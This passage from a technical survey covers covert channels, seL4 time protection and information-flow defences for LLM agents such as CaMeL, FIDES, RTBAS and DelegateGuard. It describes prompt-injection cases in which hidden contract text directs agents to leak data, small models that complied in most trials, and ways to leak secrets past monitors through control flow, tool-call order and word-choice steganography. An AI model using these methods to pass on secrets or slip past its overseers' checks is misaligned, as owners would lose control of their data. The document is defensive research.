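Everything else may differ. The theorem guarantees that after *n* steps, *p* has the same contents whether the system started from *s* or from *t*. For example, if *p* contains the mail program and the policy doesn't let the helper influence *p* directly or through other partitions, changing the summary in the helper's partition has no effect on the contents of *p*.

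Murray and colleagues proved this for a simpler description of the kernel. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, showed that the C code behaves as described, so the result carries over to the code. They had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some assembly code were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, so the result relies less on the compiler.

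The theorem applies only when somebody has set up seL4 in a particular way:

- The computer has one processor, and the partitions take turns on it in a fixed order for fixed lengths of time. Otherwise, one partition could signal to another by affecting when it runs.
- Devices can't read or write memory directly, since the kernel would not control what they did there.
- The kernel's timer is the only source of interrupts, because signals from other devices could also carry information. Programs have to check repeatedly whether a device needs attention.
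- Programs can't pass capabilities between partitions, as this could give a partition more access than the policy allows.
- Messages between partitions never make the sender wait for the receiver. If they did, the receiver could send information back by choosing when to accept a message.
- Nobody can delete a link between partitions while the system is running, since both sides would notice, even if the link was supposed to carry information only one way.

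Inside a partition, programs can still create objects and exchange and revoke capabilities. A partition can even hold a modified version of Linux with its applications. An owner could therefore run a complicated formatting program in one partition and let information flow from it only to the partition where the owner reads the result.

The proof does not cover detailed timing. The kernel ignores the timer while handling a request, so a program that makes a request just before its turn ends can delay the start of the next partition's turn. If a program in the next partition can measure the delay, it can receive a message this way. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing requests near the end of each turn, which would remove this channel but reduce performance somewhat. They argue that nobody can fully guarantee the absence of timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that an owner can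 at most expect to reduce how much information these channels carry.

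## What are covert channels, and how far can they be closed?

The seL4 proof does not cover detailed timing, so programs that share hardware may still be able to signal by slowing each other down. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for leaks of this kind, but most later writers also use it for storage channels such as the file lock.

### Sending one bit

A covert channel needs a sender inside the confinement, a receiver outside it, and something the sender can affect and the receiver can observe. Suppose a malicious helper has read the summary and has to send one bit of it to a receiver on the same computer.

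The file lock uses an open file for a 1 and a closed file for a 0. Processor load can also carry bits if the two programs take turns on one processor and have agreed on a moment in advance. The helper runs at that moment to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. The receiver also tries to run then, and checks a clock to see whether it had to wait. The processor can run only one of them at a time, so a wait means the helper sent a 1. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes this channel and a variant in which the sender uses a longer or shorter part of each turn.

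Neither program breaks an access rule, so a reference monitor that checks each request won't block either one. The sender need not be malicious. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Spectre attacks built senders out of fragments of innocent programs. When a program leaks information just by doing its normal work, engineers call this a side channel.

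Covert channels are worth looking for only after the owner has closed the ordinary routes for leaking data. The National Computer Security Center considers it pointless to look for them in a system whose rules already let a program release data through normal requests. For example, an agent that can send email can leak data that way instead of signaling through the processor.

### Storage or timing?

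The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, divides covert channels into two types. According to its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a storage channel passes information through stored state, as the file lock does. In a timing channel, such as processor load, one program varies its use of a resource and another detects the change in response time.

The disk-arm channel has features of both storage and timing channels. A disk's arm moves to wherever the next piece of data lies. The sender leaves the arm in one of two positions, and the receiver then requests data on either side of it and notes which request finishes first. The arm's position is stored state, but the receiver learns it from the order of events. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that a researcher named Wray called this a timing channel with a storage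 exploitation, or maybe a storage channel with a timing exploitation.

Storage and timing channels are also easy to convert into each other. In Lampson's file-lock example, the programs use two extra files to signal to each other when they are ready. If they read a clock instead, the same lock becomes part of a timing channel. The National Computer Security Center concludes that the two types do not differ fundamentally in theory, and says it keeps both names only to match the Orange Book.

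The terms "storage channel" and "timing channel" remain useful for describing what designers have achieved. Murray and colleagues could prove that seL4 has no storage channels because the kernel's own code determines what happens to the state it manages. Timing channels are harder to rule out because the speed of an operation also depends on hardware that the kernel can't fully monitor or control.

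### Finding the channels

Millen first heard of covert channels at the research organisation MITRE, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula rules. The kernel's designer explained that a high-clearance program could use up the disk quota and a lower-clearance one could detect this. The proof was correct, but the rules it covered did not treat the quota as something a program could write to.

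Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a systematic way to look for such gaps. An analyst lists every piece of state that programs share and every operation they can request, then marks which operations change each piece of state and which reveal something about it. This simplified matrix draws on the National Computer Security Center's examples from Unix:

| Shared state | Open a file | Close a file | Create a file | Start a process | Request system information |
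|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of open files | change, reveal | change | change, reveal | change | |
| Amount of free disk space | | | change | | reveal |
| Name of the computer | | | | | reveal |

A row is a possible channel if a confined program can use one of its "change" operations and an outside program can use one of its "reveal" operations. The computer's name is safe because no operation here changes it. Free disk space is a possible channel because "creating" a file that already exists empties it, which frees space. The table of open files is another, because the sender can fill the last slot and make the receiver's attempt to open a file fail.

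The analyst still has to check whether each pair of operations can send a signal. For example, starting a process changes a counter in the table of open files but doesn't use up a slot, so it can't send this signal. The analyst can dismiss that entry or give the counter its own row.

Kemmerer's matrix gives better assurance than an unstructured search, but it does not guarantee that an analyst will find every channel, as Crowell and colleagues note, because the analyst can leave out a row. Automated tools that traced information through a formal specification tended to report channels that did not exist. Millen remembers that people preferred the matrix partly because they could fill it in from a summary of the system's commands, although Millen does not recommend relying on a summary. The National Computer Security Center advises checking the source code as well.

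A covert channel cannot always be removed once it is found. Unix refuses to delete a directory that contains files. A program with a high clearance can therefore signal to one with a low clearance by adding or removing a file in a directory. The low-clearance program reads the signal by trying to delete the directory and seeing whether it fails. The Multics operating system deleted such directories along with their contents, so it did not have this channel. Changing the rule in Unix would break programs that rely on it.

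### How much can a noisy channel carry?

Around 1976, Tom Van Vleck told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs running on a busy Multics system at MIT. The second program printed whatever someone typed into the first, after a few seconds' delay and at the speed of a teletype. *Timing Channels* (Van Vleck, 1990) explains that the first program sent the text by reading certain pages of a public file or leaving them alone, and the second timed its own reads to find out which pages were already in memory. Other users' activity caused only an occasional wrong letter.

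Information theory explains why noise did so little to stop the message. Suppose each use of a channel sends a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the wrong one with probability *p*, whichever was sent and whatever happened before. If the sender uses both symbols equally often, each symbol would carry one bit without noise. The noise leaves the receiver with an uncertainty of H(*p*) bits about what the sender sent, and the capacity C is what remains:

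```
H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)
C    = 1 - H(p)   bits per use
```

With 10% errors, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so each use carries about 0.531 bits. Ten uses a second carry about 5.3 bits a second, and a 256-bit key passes in about 48 seconds. The capacity falls to zero only when half of the symbols are wrong, because the receiver then does no better than guessing. For any lower error rate, a suitable code can make the remaining errors as rare as the sender likes, at any speed below the capacity.

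Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, derived this formula for a small machine with two states, where any user's input flips the state. Other users' flips add noise, and if their number is equally likely to be even or odd, the sender can get nothing through. But noise protects a secret only if the receiver can't predict it. A receiver who knows how many flips the others made can correct for them, and the channel then carries a full bit per use.

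The National Computer Security Center tells evaluators to assume that no other programs are running when they measure a covert channel, because other programs can cut its rate by up to about 75% but may not always be there. In one measurement of a channel that used a table of file records in Unix, the sender needed an average of 3.05 milliseconds to set a bit, the receiver needed 12.1 to read it, and switching between them twice took 6. The total was 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second.

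Whether anyone used covert channels outside the laboratory was a sensitive question for a long time. Millen reports that the security specialist Bob Morris finally answered it at a workshop with a single word, "Yes." To use a covert channel, an attacker has to plant a program, have it find the right data and keep a receiver running alongside it, all without setting off an alarm.

### Testing the Orange Book's thresholds

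The Orange Book calls a covert channel's rate "high" above 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings, since removing every slow channel could slow the system too much. It also recommends that systems be able to record, where possible, the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

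These thresholds don't depend on the size of the secret. The table shows how long three secrets would take to leak: a 256-bit key, a ten-page contract of 30,000 characters at eight bits each, and a language model with a trillion parameters at four bits each.

| Rate | Key | Contract | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits a second | 43 minutes | 28 days | 1.3 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.8 days | 127,000 years |
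| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 40 minutes | 1,270 years |

Even the "high" rate is harmless for the model, but keeping a channel to the "acceptable" rate does not protect the key. A leak slow enough to escape the recording rule would still pass the whole key within an hour. The National Computer Security Center calculated that the channel through Unix directories ran at about half a bit a second, which is enough to pass a key in a little over eight minutes. Millen made the same objection using a 512-bit key, and added that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits a second and are nearly unavoidable.

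An owner would do better to set the limit on covert channels by the size of the secret and how long the helper holds it. If the helper holds a 256-bit key for an hour, all of its covert channels together must carry well under 0.07 bits a second to keep most of the key from leaking. It is usually easier not to give the helper the key.

### Cheap repairs and imprecise clocks

Some covert channels can be slowed with little effect on normal work. Many systems number processes in order, so a receiver that starts two processes can tell from their numbers whether another program started one in between. The National Computer Security Center estimates that this channel carries 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce that rate to almost zero with negligible loss of speed. Other channels work by filling a table, and the system can slow these by adding a delay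 whenever a request fails because the table is full. Ordinary programs rarely trigger that error, so the delay rarely affects them.

Timing channels need a broader remedy. Lipner's virtual clock would work only if every operation appeared to take the same time no matter how busy the machine was. A later system, StopWatch, ran three copies of each program and released each output at the median of the three copies' times. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes StopWatch as effective but very slow.

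Digital Equipment Corporation tried a milder approach, fuzzy time, in a security kernel for its VAX computers. Several processors shared one bus to memory. A sender on one processor could flood the bus with requests or leave it idle, and a receiver on another could detect the difference by timing its own requests. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, puts this channel's rate at more than 1,000 bits a second.

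Fuzzy time makes every clock available to a program noisy (Hu 1992). The kernel held back anything that could serve as a clock, including timer signals and notices that a disk operation had finished, and delivered it at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver could then take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000, and the sender could not tell when the readings happened. This used 5% to 6% of processor time.

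Hu reported that the bus channel then carried less than ten bits a second. Gray learned from the developers that they had measured this by writing an attack and timing it. Such a test proves that the channel can carry at least the measured rate, but a cleverer attack might get more through. Hu and Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and found the problem intractable. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond interval and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second, which redesigning the scheduler could reduce or close.

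Gray lists further drawbacks. Programs that need accurate time can't run on such a system, and every disk request may have to wait for one random tick on the way out and another on the way back. The kernel also uses so many random numbers that its designers settled for lower-quality ones, and if an attacker can predict them, much of the protection is lost. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revisited the idea for cloud computing, examining how to deny precise timers to virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine.

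### One-way messages and fixed partitions

A system may need to let data into a confined area without letting any out. Suppose the document store sends pages to the confined helper and waits for an acknowledgement of each one. The helper can send information back by acknowledging some pages quickly and others slowly.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Data Pump sits between the sender and the receiver and adds random delays to the acknowledgements, so their timing carries less information. This slows delivery. The pump also can't hide the receiver's speed completely, because if the sender never slowed down for a slow receiver, the pump would eventually run out of room for waiting messages.

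Fixed partitions can close a channel without adding noise. Van Vleck concluded from Mullen's demonstration that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel between them. To close the processor-load channel, the scheduler has to give each group of programs its own time slots and leave the processor idle when a group doesn't need its slot. For computers with several processors, the National Computer Security Center suggests running only programs of the same security level at the same time. In the worst case, where every waiting program has a different level, this leaves all but one processor idle.

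Gray's design for the bus combines the two approaches. At each tick of a central clock, a random bit puts the bus in either a secure or an insecure mode. An administrator chooses how often each mode occurs, trading speed against leakage. Unlike with fuzzy time, Gray could calculate the channel's capacity under this design, and keeping the bus in secure mode all the time closes the channel.

### Time protection in seL4

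Modern processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories much faster than main memory. A receiver can fill a cache with its own data, let the sender run, then time how long its data takes to read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used. Processors also keep other traces of recent activity, such as guesses about which way a program will branch.

Ge and colleagues changed seL4 to prevent programs from sharing these traces, and called the result time protection. It has four main parts:

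- When the processor switches from one partition to another, the kernel clears the small caches and other traces inside the processor core.
- The kernel divides the larger caches by giving each partition memory that maps to a separate part of them.
- Each partition gets its own copy of the kernel, because running the kernel's code also leaves traces in the caches.
- Every switch takes the same, worst-case time. Otherwise, the time needed to clear a cache would reveal how much the last program had written.

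Separate kernels turned out to be necessary. When only the programs' own memory was divided, a sender could transmit 0.79 bits per use of the channel by making different requests to the shared kernel. At one use every two milliseconds, that is 395 bits a second. Separate kernels cut the leak to 0.0006 bits per use. Ge and colleagues treat anything below 0.001 bits as closed or negligible, but if the remaining leak is real and not a measurement error, it still carries 0.3 bits a second at the same rate, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes.

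They also measured several hardware channels. The figures are in thousandths of a bit per use:

| Shared hardware | Without protection | With time protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| Intel, record of branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 |

To separate leaks from chance, Ge and colleagues shuffled the receiver's readings to break any link with the sender's signals, then measured the apparent leak that remained. Only the 50.5 in this table clearly exceeds that level. They attribute it to the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the figure to 6.4.

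Most test programs on the Intel machine slowed down by less than 2% when limited to half of the cache, and making every switch take the same time added about 0.7%. The protection works only if one partition runs at a time, whether on one core or on all of them together. Ge and colleagues did not address the memory bus, a channel they thought was probably impossible to close on the hardware of the time.

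### Can anyone prove that timing is safe?

The Intel result shows that an operating system can clear only what the hardware lets it clear. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) tested seL4's defences on a processor whose design anyone can modify. Without help from the hardware, the defences had high overhead and did not close every channel. Adding one instruction that clears the hidden state closed all five channels in the test. Buckley and colleagues report that this instruction, `fence.t`, increased chip area by 0.4%. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*, lists a 2024 version for faster processors that execute instructions out of order.

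Buckley and colleagues tried to use `fence.t` to extend the seL4 proof to timing. Processor makers don't publish exactly how their caches behave, so no proof can follow every memory access. Their proof instead tracks every address a partition might touch. If those addresses all lie in that partition's share of memory, and the hardware clears everything else at each switch, no other partition can detect what it did.

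The result guarantees time protection only for kernels proved to respect these address limits, on hardware that meets a written list of requirements. It also assumes a single core and no communication between partitions. During this work, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in the earlier design. It read shared kernel data into the cache before each switch to put the cache into a known state, but ordinary reads can't guarantee that state.

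In 2023 the researchers had made little progress on connecting the result to seL4's C code. In a workshop abstract, Sison (2026) writes that the proof relies entirely on the new agreement about what hardware must do. In the September 2026 talk *Where are we with time protection*, Sison said that the verification was still under way, but that a new approach had removed the main reason the changes kept breaking the existing proofs. Sison also presented a way for partitions to exchange messages under time protection. Ordinary seL4 notifications have the same problem as the pump, because how long one takes to send depends on the state of the receiver's memory.

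### What shared machines still leak

Processor designers keep adding features that save time or space, and each one can create a new covert channel. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) examines a shared cache that compresses its contents. Compressed data takes longer to read, and a sender can use the difference in read time to transmit about 2.9 million bits a second with a 1% error rate. The standard cache method reached 220,000 bits a second in the same test setup.

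With 1% errors, the capacity formula gives about 92% of the rate, or roughly 2.7 million bits a second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter model that would take 127,000 years to send at the Orange Book's acceptable rate would take about 17 days. The receiver would have to share the machine with the sender all that time and have somewhere to store the data, but the channel's slowness would no longer protect the model.

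Cloud providers run many customers' programs on one machine, usually isolated in virtual machines or containers. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) found that, despite this isolation, a program can sometimes learn which files the host already holds in memory by timing its reads. Mullen's programs used the same effect on Multics. The channel depends on the storage system giving both sides access to files in the host's shared memory, so a stronger kind of virtual machine does not necessarily remove it.

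The graphics processors that run language models also share hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a channel between two of these processors through the host computer's memory. Time protection does not cover the connections that several cores use at once or the controllers that manage main memory.

For most cloud machines, Ge and colleagues aimed only to keep one customer from spying on another. They did not try to stop programs from deliberately leaking data, because a program with a network connection can always signal to the outside. An owner who needs confinement has to cut the helper's network connection and, to be safe from the channels that hardware leaves open, run it on a computer that no untrusted program shares, which gives up the savings of a shared machine. Even then, the wording of the formatted summary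 that the helper must return can carry a hidden message.

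## Can an LLM agent that has read secrets be kept from passing them on?

The summary has to leave the helper, so the owner can't close every sink. Information-flow control is the usual way to decide which data may reach which sink. It labels each piece of data, for example with a list of who may read it, and checks the label before the data reaches a sink.

### Why a model's output is hard to label

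In an ordinary program, a system can track labels through the code. If the program adds a secret number to a public one, the sum is secret, but a third number that never mixes with the secret stays public. A language model has no such code through which to track labels. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in theory, anything in an agent's history can influence its next tool call. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its input.

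Labels get stricter as a model combines data, an effect engineers call label creep. Suppose the owner and a lawyer may read the contract, while the owner and the helper's supplier may read a style guide. A text that draws on both may go only to the owner, the only person on both lists. Once the office agent has read the contract, everything it writes carries the contract's label, even a comment about an unrelated bug.

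In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much label creep reduces task completion. Their labels recorded who may read a piece of data and whether an outsider could have written it. They used the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test set that also includes prompt-injection attacks. An agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack messaging tasks without label checks, but 37.5% and 20% when software checked the labels before each tool call.

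Changing how the agents are connected helps only partly. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the number and arrangement of agents in a simulator and found that no design fully prevented the loss. At some point, somebody has to decide to release a particular piece of data despite its label, which is called declassification.

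### Writing the plan before reading the data

One way to limit label creep is to have the decisions made by a model that never sees the secret. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, develops an idea that Willison had proposed two years earlier. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
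2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from a document, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tags and allows or refuses the call.

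A plan for the office agent might look like this:

```
contract = read_document("contract")
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", contract)
send_mail(to = owner, body = summary)
```

If a line hidden in the contract tells AI systems to mail the contract to an outside address, only the quarantined model reads that line, and that model can't send mail. The line could still make the summary wrong. If the plan itself called for mailing the summary to someone not allowed to read the contract, the policy function would block the email.

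*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. Turning on its policies cut the number of completed runs by almost half, from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Some of these tasks are inherently unsafe. One asks the agent to read a file and make whatever payment the file requests, which a strict policy has to refuse.

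Writing the whole plan in advance is also difficult when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. These agents' plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

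### What CaMeL's tags miss

A program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses a leak of this kind, which researchers have known about since the 1970s. Adapted to the contract, it looks like this:

```
large = true
small = true
if settlement > 500000: small = false
if small: large = false
if large: post_comment("Hello")
```

If the settlement is over 500,000, the third line changes `small`, and the interpreter marks it as secret. The program then skips the change to `large`, so `large` stays true and public, and the comment appears. Otherwise, the program never changes `small`, which stays public. The fourth line then sets `large` to false, and no comment appears. `large` is public in both cases, and anyone who watches the repository learns whether the settlement is over 500,000.

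A second leak comes from the loop that lets CaMeL retry after an error. The loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks tags, and a secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt. Each attempt can therefore reveal one bit, so 256 attempts could reveal a 256-bit key. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and censor the error messages to reduce it, but this gives no formal guarantee.

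Tallam and Miller also describe leaks through timing, through errors that occur only for certain secrets, and through loops. For example, if a plan loops to make one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

The privileged model writes its plan before anyone opens the contract, so text in the contract can't add such code. The plan would contain it only if the model were malicious or received a request that an attacker had tampered with. CaMeL assumes neither happens, whereas Lampson's confined program may have been written to leak.

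Garby and colleagues closed both gaps with a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved, using a proof assistant to check each step, that secrets can affect public results only through whether the program finishes. Their agent first tests its plan on invented data, so the errors it learns from can't depend on real secrets. With its checks on, the agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL, partly because its plans could declare some untrusted data trustworthy. Removing that option reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

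### Tracking labels while the agent works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time but hides data that would make the label on its history stricter. For the contract, it could work as follows:

1. The office agent asks to read the contract. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, `#contract`.
2. The agent asks a quarantined model to summarise `#contract`. FIDES stores the result in `#summary`, which inherits the contract's label.
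3. The agent asks to mail `#summary` to the owner. FIDES puts in the text, checks that every recipient may read it, and sends the mail.

The planning model has not seen the contract, so it can still comment on the code repository. Other tasks require it to know something about the contract, such as whether it calls for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and record in the label that the answer carries at most one bit. A policy may then allow the answer where it would block free text. But 256 such answers could reveal a 256-bit key, so a policy that allows them for confidential data would also have to limit their number.

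The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. No attack that broke the policies succeeded against either agent. In the experiments, FIDES hid only data that outsiders could have written, so the results don't show how well an agent works when FIDES also hides confidential data.

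Costa and colleagues state that FIDES prevents only direct flows of data. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, and their model does not cover timing or the length of network messages. Eight different calls can come in 40,320 orders, enough to encode 15 bits, and the order of 58 different calls can encode a 256-bit key. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this leak because doing so would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

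RTBAS, from Zhong and colleagues, looks for the parts of the agent's history that the next step needs. In one version a second language model picks them out, and in the other a small neural network does, using measurements of how strongly each part influences the output. RTBAS combines the labels of the chosen parts, then blacks out everything with a stricter label before the main model continues. If the screening misses a needed passage with a stricter label, the main model can't see it, so the mistake harms the agent's work but doesn't reveal the secret. The second model reads the whole history, though, so its choice of what to black out could depend on a secret.

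If the combined label doesn't permit a tool call, RTBAS asks the user. In 37 test cases with private data, it asked unnecessarily in three cases with the language model and in six with the neural network, compared with 11 for a system that asked before every call. On AgentDojo, where RTBAS skipped such calls instead of asking, task completion fell by 10% with the language model and 7.4% with the network. The drop was largest on Slack tasks, where completion was only 22% and 33%, because many of them involve acting on text from untrusted websites. Either version roughly doubled the time and cost per task.

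Zhong and colleagues assume that every label is correct and that the attacker knows nothing about timing. They also warn that tools can remove labels. For example, if one tool may send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data, an agent can send itself a secret and read it back without the label.

These results are mainly evidence about prompt injection. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking attacks needed tool calls that would never appear in a plan written beforehand, so those attacks would fail even without label checks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the main systems of this kind and found that most control actions well but handle leaks and side channels poorly. Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is trustworthy, though it may be deceived.

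### DelegateGuard's grants

Labels describe the data, but they don't record which agent may use it, who gave that agent access, or whether the owner has since cancelled the task. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a reference monitor of the same name that adds this information. Its main example also has an agent that summarises a confidential contract and a helper that formats the summary.

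When the owner sets a task, a trusted component called the adapter creates the first grant. Each grant has seven parts. The table shows suitable grants for the two agents, though the delegation limits are only examples.

| Part | Office agent's grant | Helper's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Office agent | Helper |
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Labels of data it may carry | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
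| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | Reply to the owner, internal storage | Reply to the owner |
| Further levels of delegation | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked | No | No |

An agent uses a grant through a capability, which the monitor looks up in its own table. Each capability also records the one it came from. The monitor permits an action only if all six of these conditions hold:

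- The agent requesting the action holds the capability.
- The purpose of the action falls within the purpose of the grant.
- The grant includes the operation.
- The grant includes every label on the data.
- The grant includes the sink.
- Nobody has revoked the capability or any capability above it in the chain.

Suppose the contract contains an instruction to send the restrictive clauses to an outside web address. If the helper tries to follow it, the fifth condition fails and the monitor blocks the request, whether or not the helper detected the attack.

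When an agent delegates, the attenuation rule requires the new grant's purpose to fall within the old grant's purpose. The new grant's labels, operations and sinks must all come from the old grant's lists. The office agent can't give the helper the outside address as a sink, because it doesn't have that sink itself. The new grant must also allow fewer further levels of delegation than the old one. The monitor blocks delegation from a grant that has been revoked or has no levels left.

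Revoking a capability also revokes everything below it, as in Redell's family tree. For example, if the owner cancels the summary while the helper's job is still in a queue, the helper may start later with a capability that looks valid, but the sixth condition fails. PORTICO ends a grant when a step of the work is complete, whereas a grant in DelegateGuard lasts until somebody revokes it. The prototype doesn't include expiry times.

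### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues first gave injected instructions to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. Every one of these proposals fell outside the grant, so DelegateGuard blocked them all, as any correct implementation of the rules would.

A harder test used 26 scripted attacks on five kinds of office work. Some asked for a forbidden sink or a wider grant, as before. Others stayed within the agent's grant, for example by leaving the label off secret data, passing a secret to another agent through shared memory, or putting it in a permitted message that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives:

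| Method | Attacks that leaked the secret, of 26 | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Label checks alone | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 0 | 4 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of sinks, but it did better at blocking actions after a task was cancelled. Tran-Truong and colleagues cancelled the main task in each of the five kinds of work, and the helper then tried to send its result to the usual sink. The fixed list permitted all five attempts because the sink was still on it, while DelegateGuard refused them all. The results were the same when the helper tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink.

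The output filter blocked any message that contained the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because a summary for the owner is supposed to contain confidential material. Detection was also unusually easy, since the filter only had to look for a marker planted in the secret data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tested a more realistic filter and found that it failed mainly when an agent reworded the secret. An agent might also split one fact across several messages, each of which looks harmless.

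DelegateGuard's protection depends on getting the first grant right. In another test, the adapter added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, and 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on a revoked capability. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked all the legitimate work, so an owner would notice them quickly. But an unnecessary destination causes no errors, so an owner may not notice it until somebody uses it.

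### Leaks through a permitted sink

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks came from the code-review task, in which the agent is supposed to post a comment that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard is a monitor that decides by looking at the agent, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but not at what a message contains or how long it is. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that no such monitor can prevent these leaks, because if it permits an agent to use a sink that outsiders can see, the agent can send any secret through it.

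Suppose the monitor lets the office agent post the comment "Fixed the typo in line 12". The agent then replaces this text with the settlement figure and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. The monitor receives the same information as before, so it has to permit this comment too, and anyone who reads the repository learns the figure.

In the proof, both requests have the same label. A system that tracked labels reliably could refuse the second comment, because the figure would carry the contract's label. DelegateGuard's prototype can't do this, since it relies on the agent to declare its data's labels. Even reliable labels don't help in the code-review task, because the agent has a legitimate reason to use the confidential report of the security flaw in its comment.

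The owner can reduce the risk by giving the office agent a separate grant for each duty. DelegateGuard checks labels and sinks separately, so a single grant covering both the contract and the repository would let the agent post the contract there. With two grants, the agent would have to declare a false label to post it there.

Lampson used the term "legitimate channel" for a permitted sink that outsiders can see. In his example, the customer keeps secrets out of the supplier's bill by calculating the amount independently. An agent's owner can't do the same with a summary, because an owner who already knew the correct wording wouldn't need the agent to write it.

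The owner can instead approve each text before the agent sends it. *Agent libOS* (2026) supports this with a permit that works once, for one agent, one destination and one exact text, although the permit can't control what the recipient does afterwards. A careful owner would notice a settlement figure in a comment about a typo, but would probably miss one that the agent had encoded in its choice of words.

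### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit equally well. If "contract" and "agreement" are equally natural at some point in a summary, the choice between them can carry one bit. A receiver who knows which word stands for 0 and which for 1 can read the bit, while other readers see a normal sentence.

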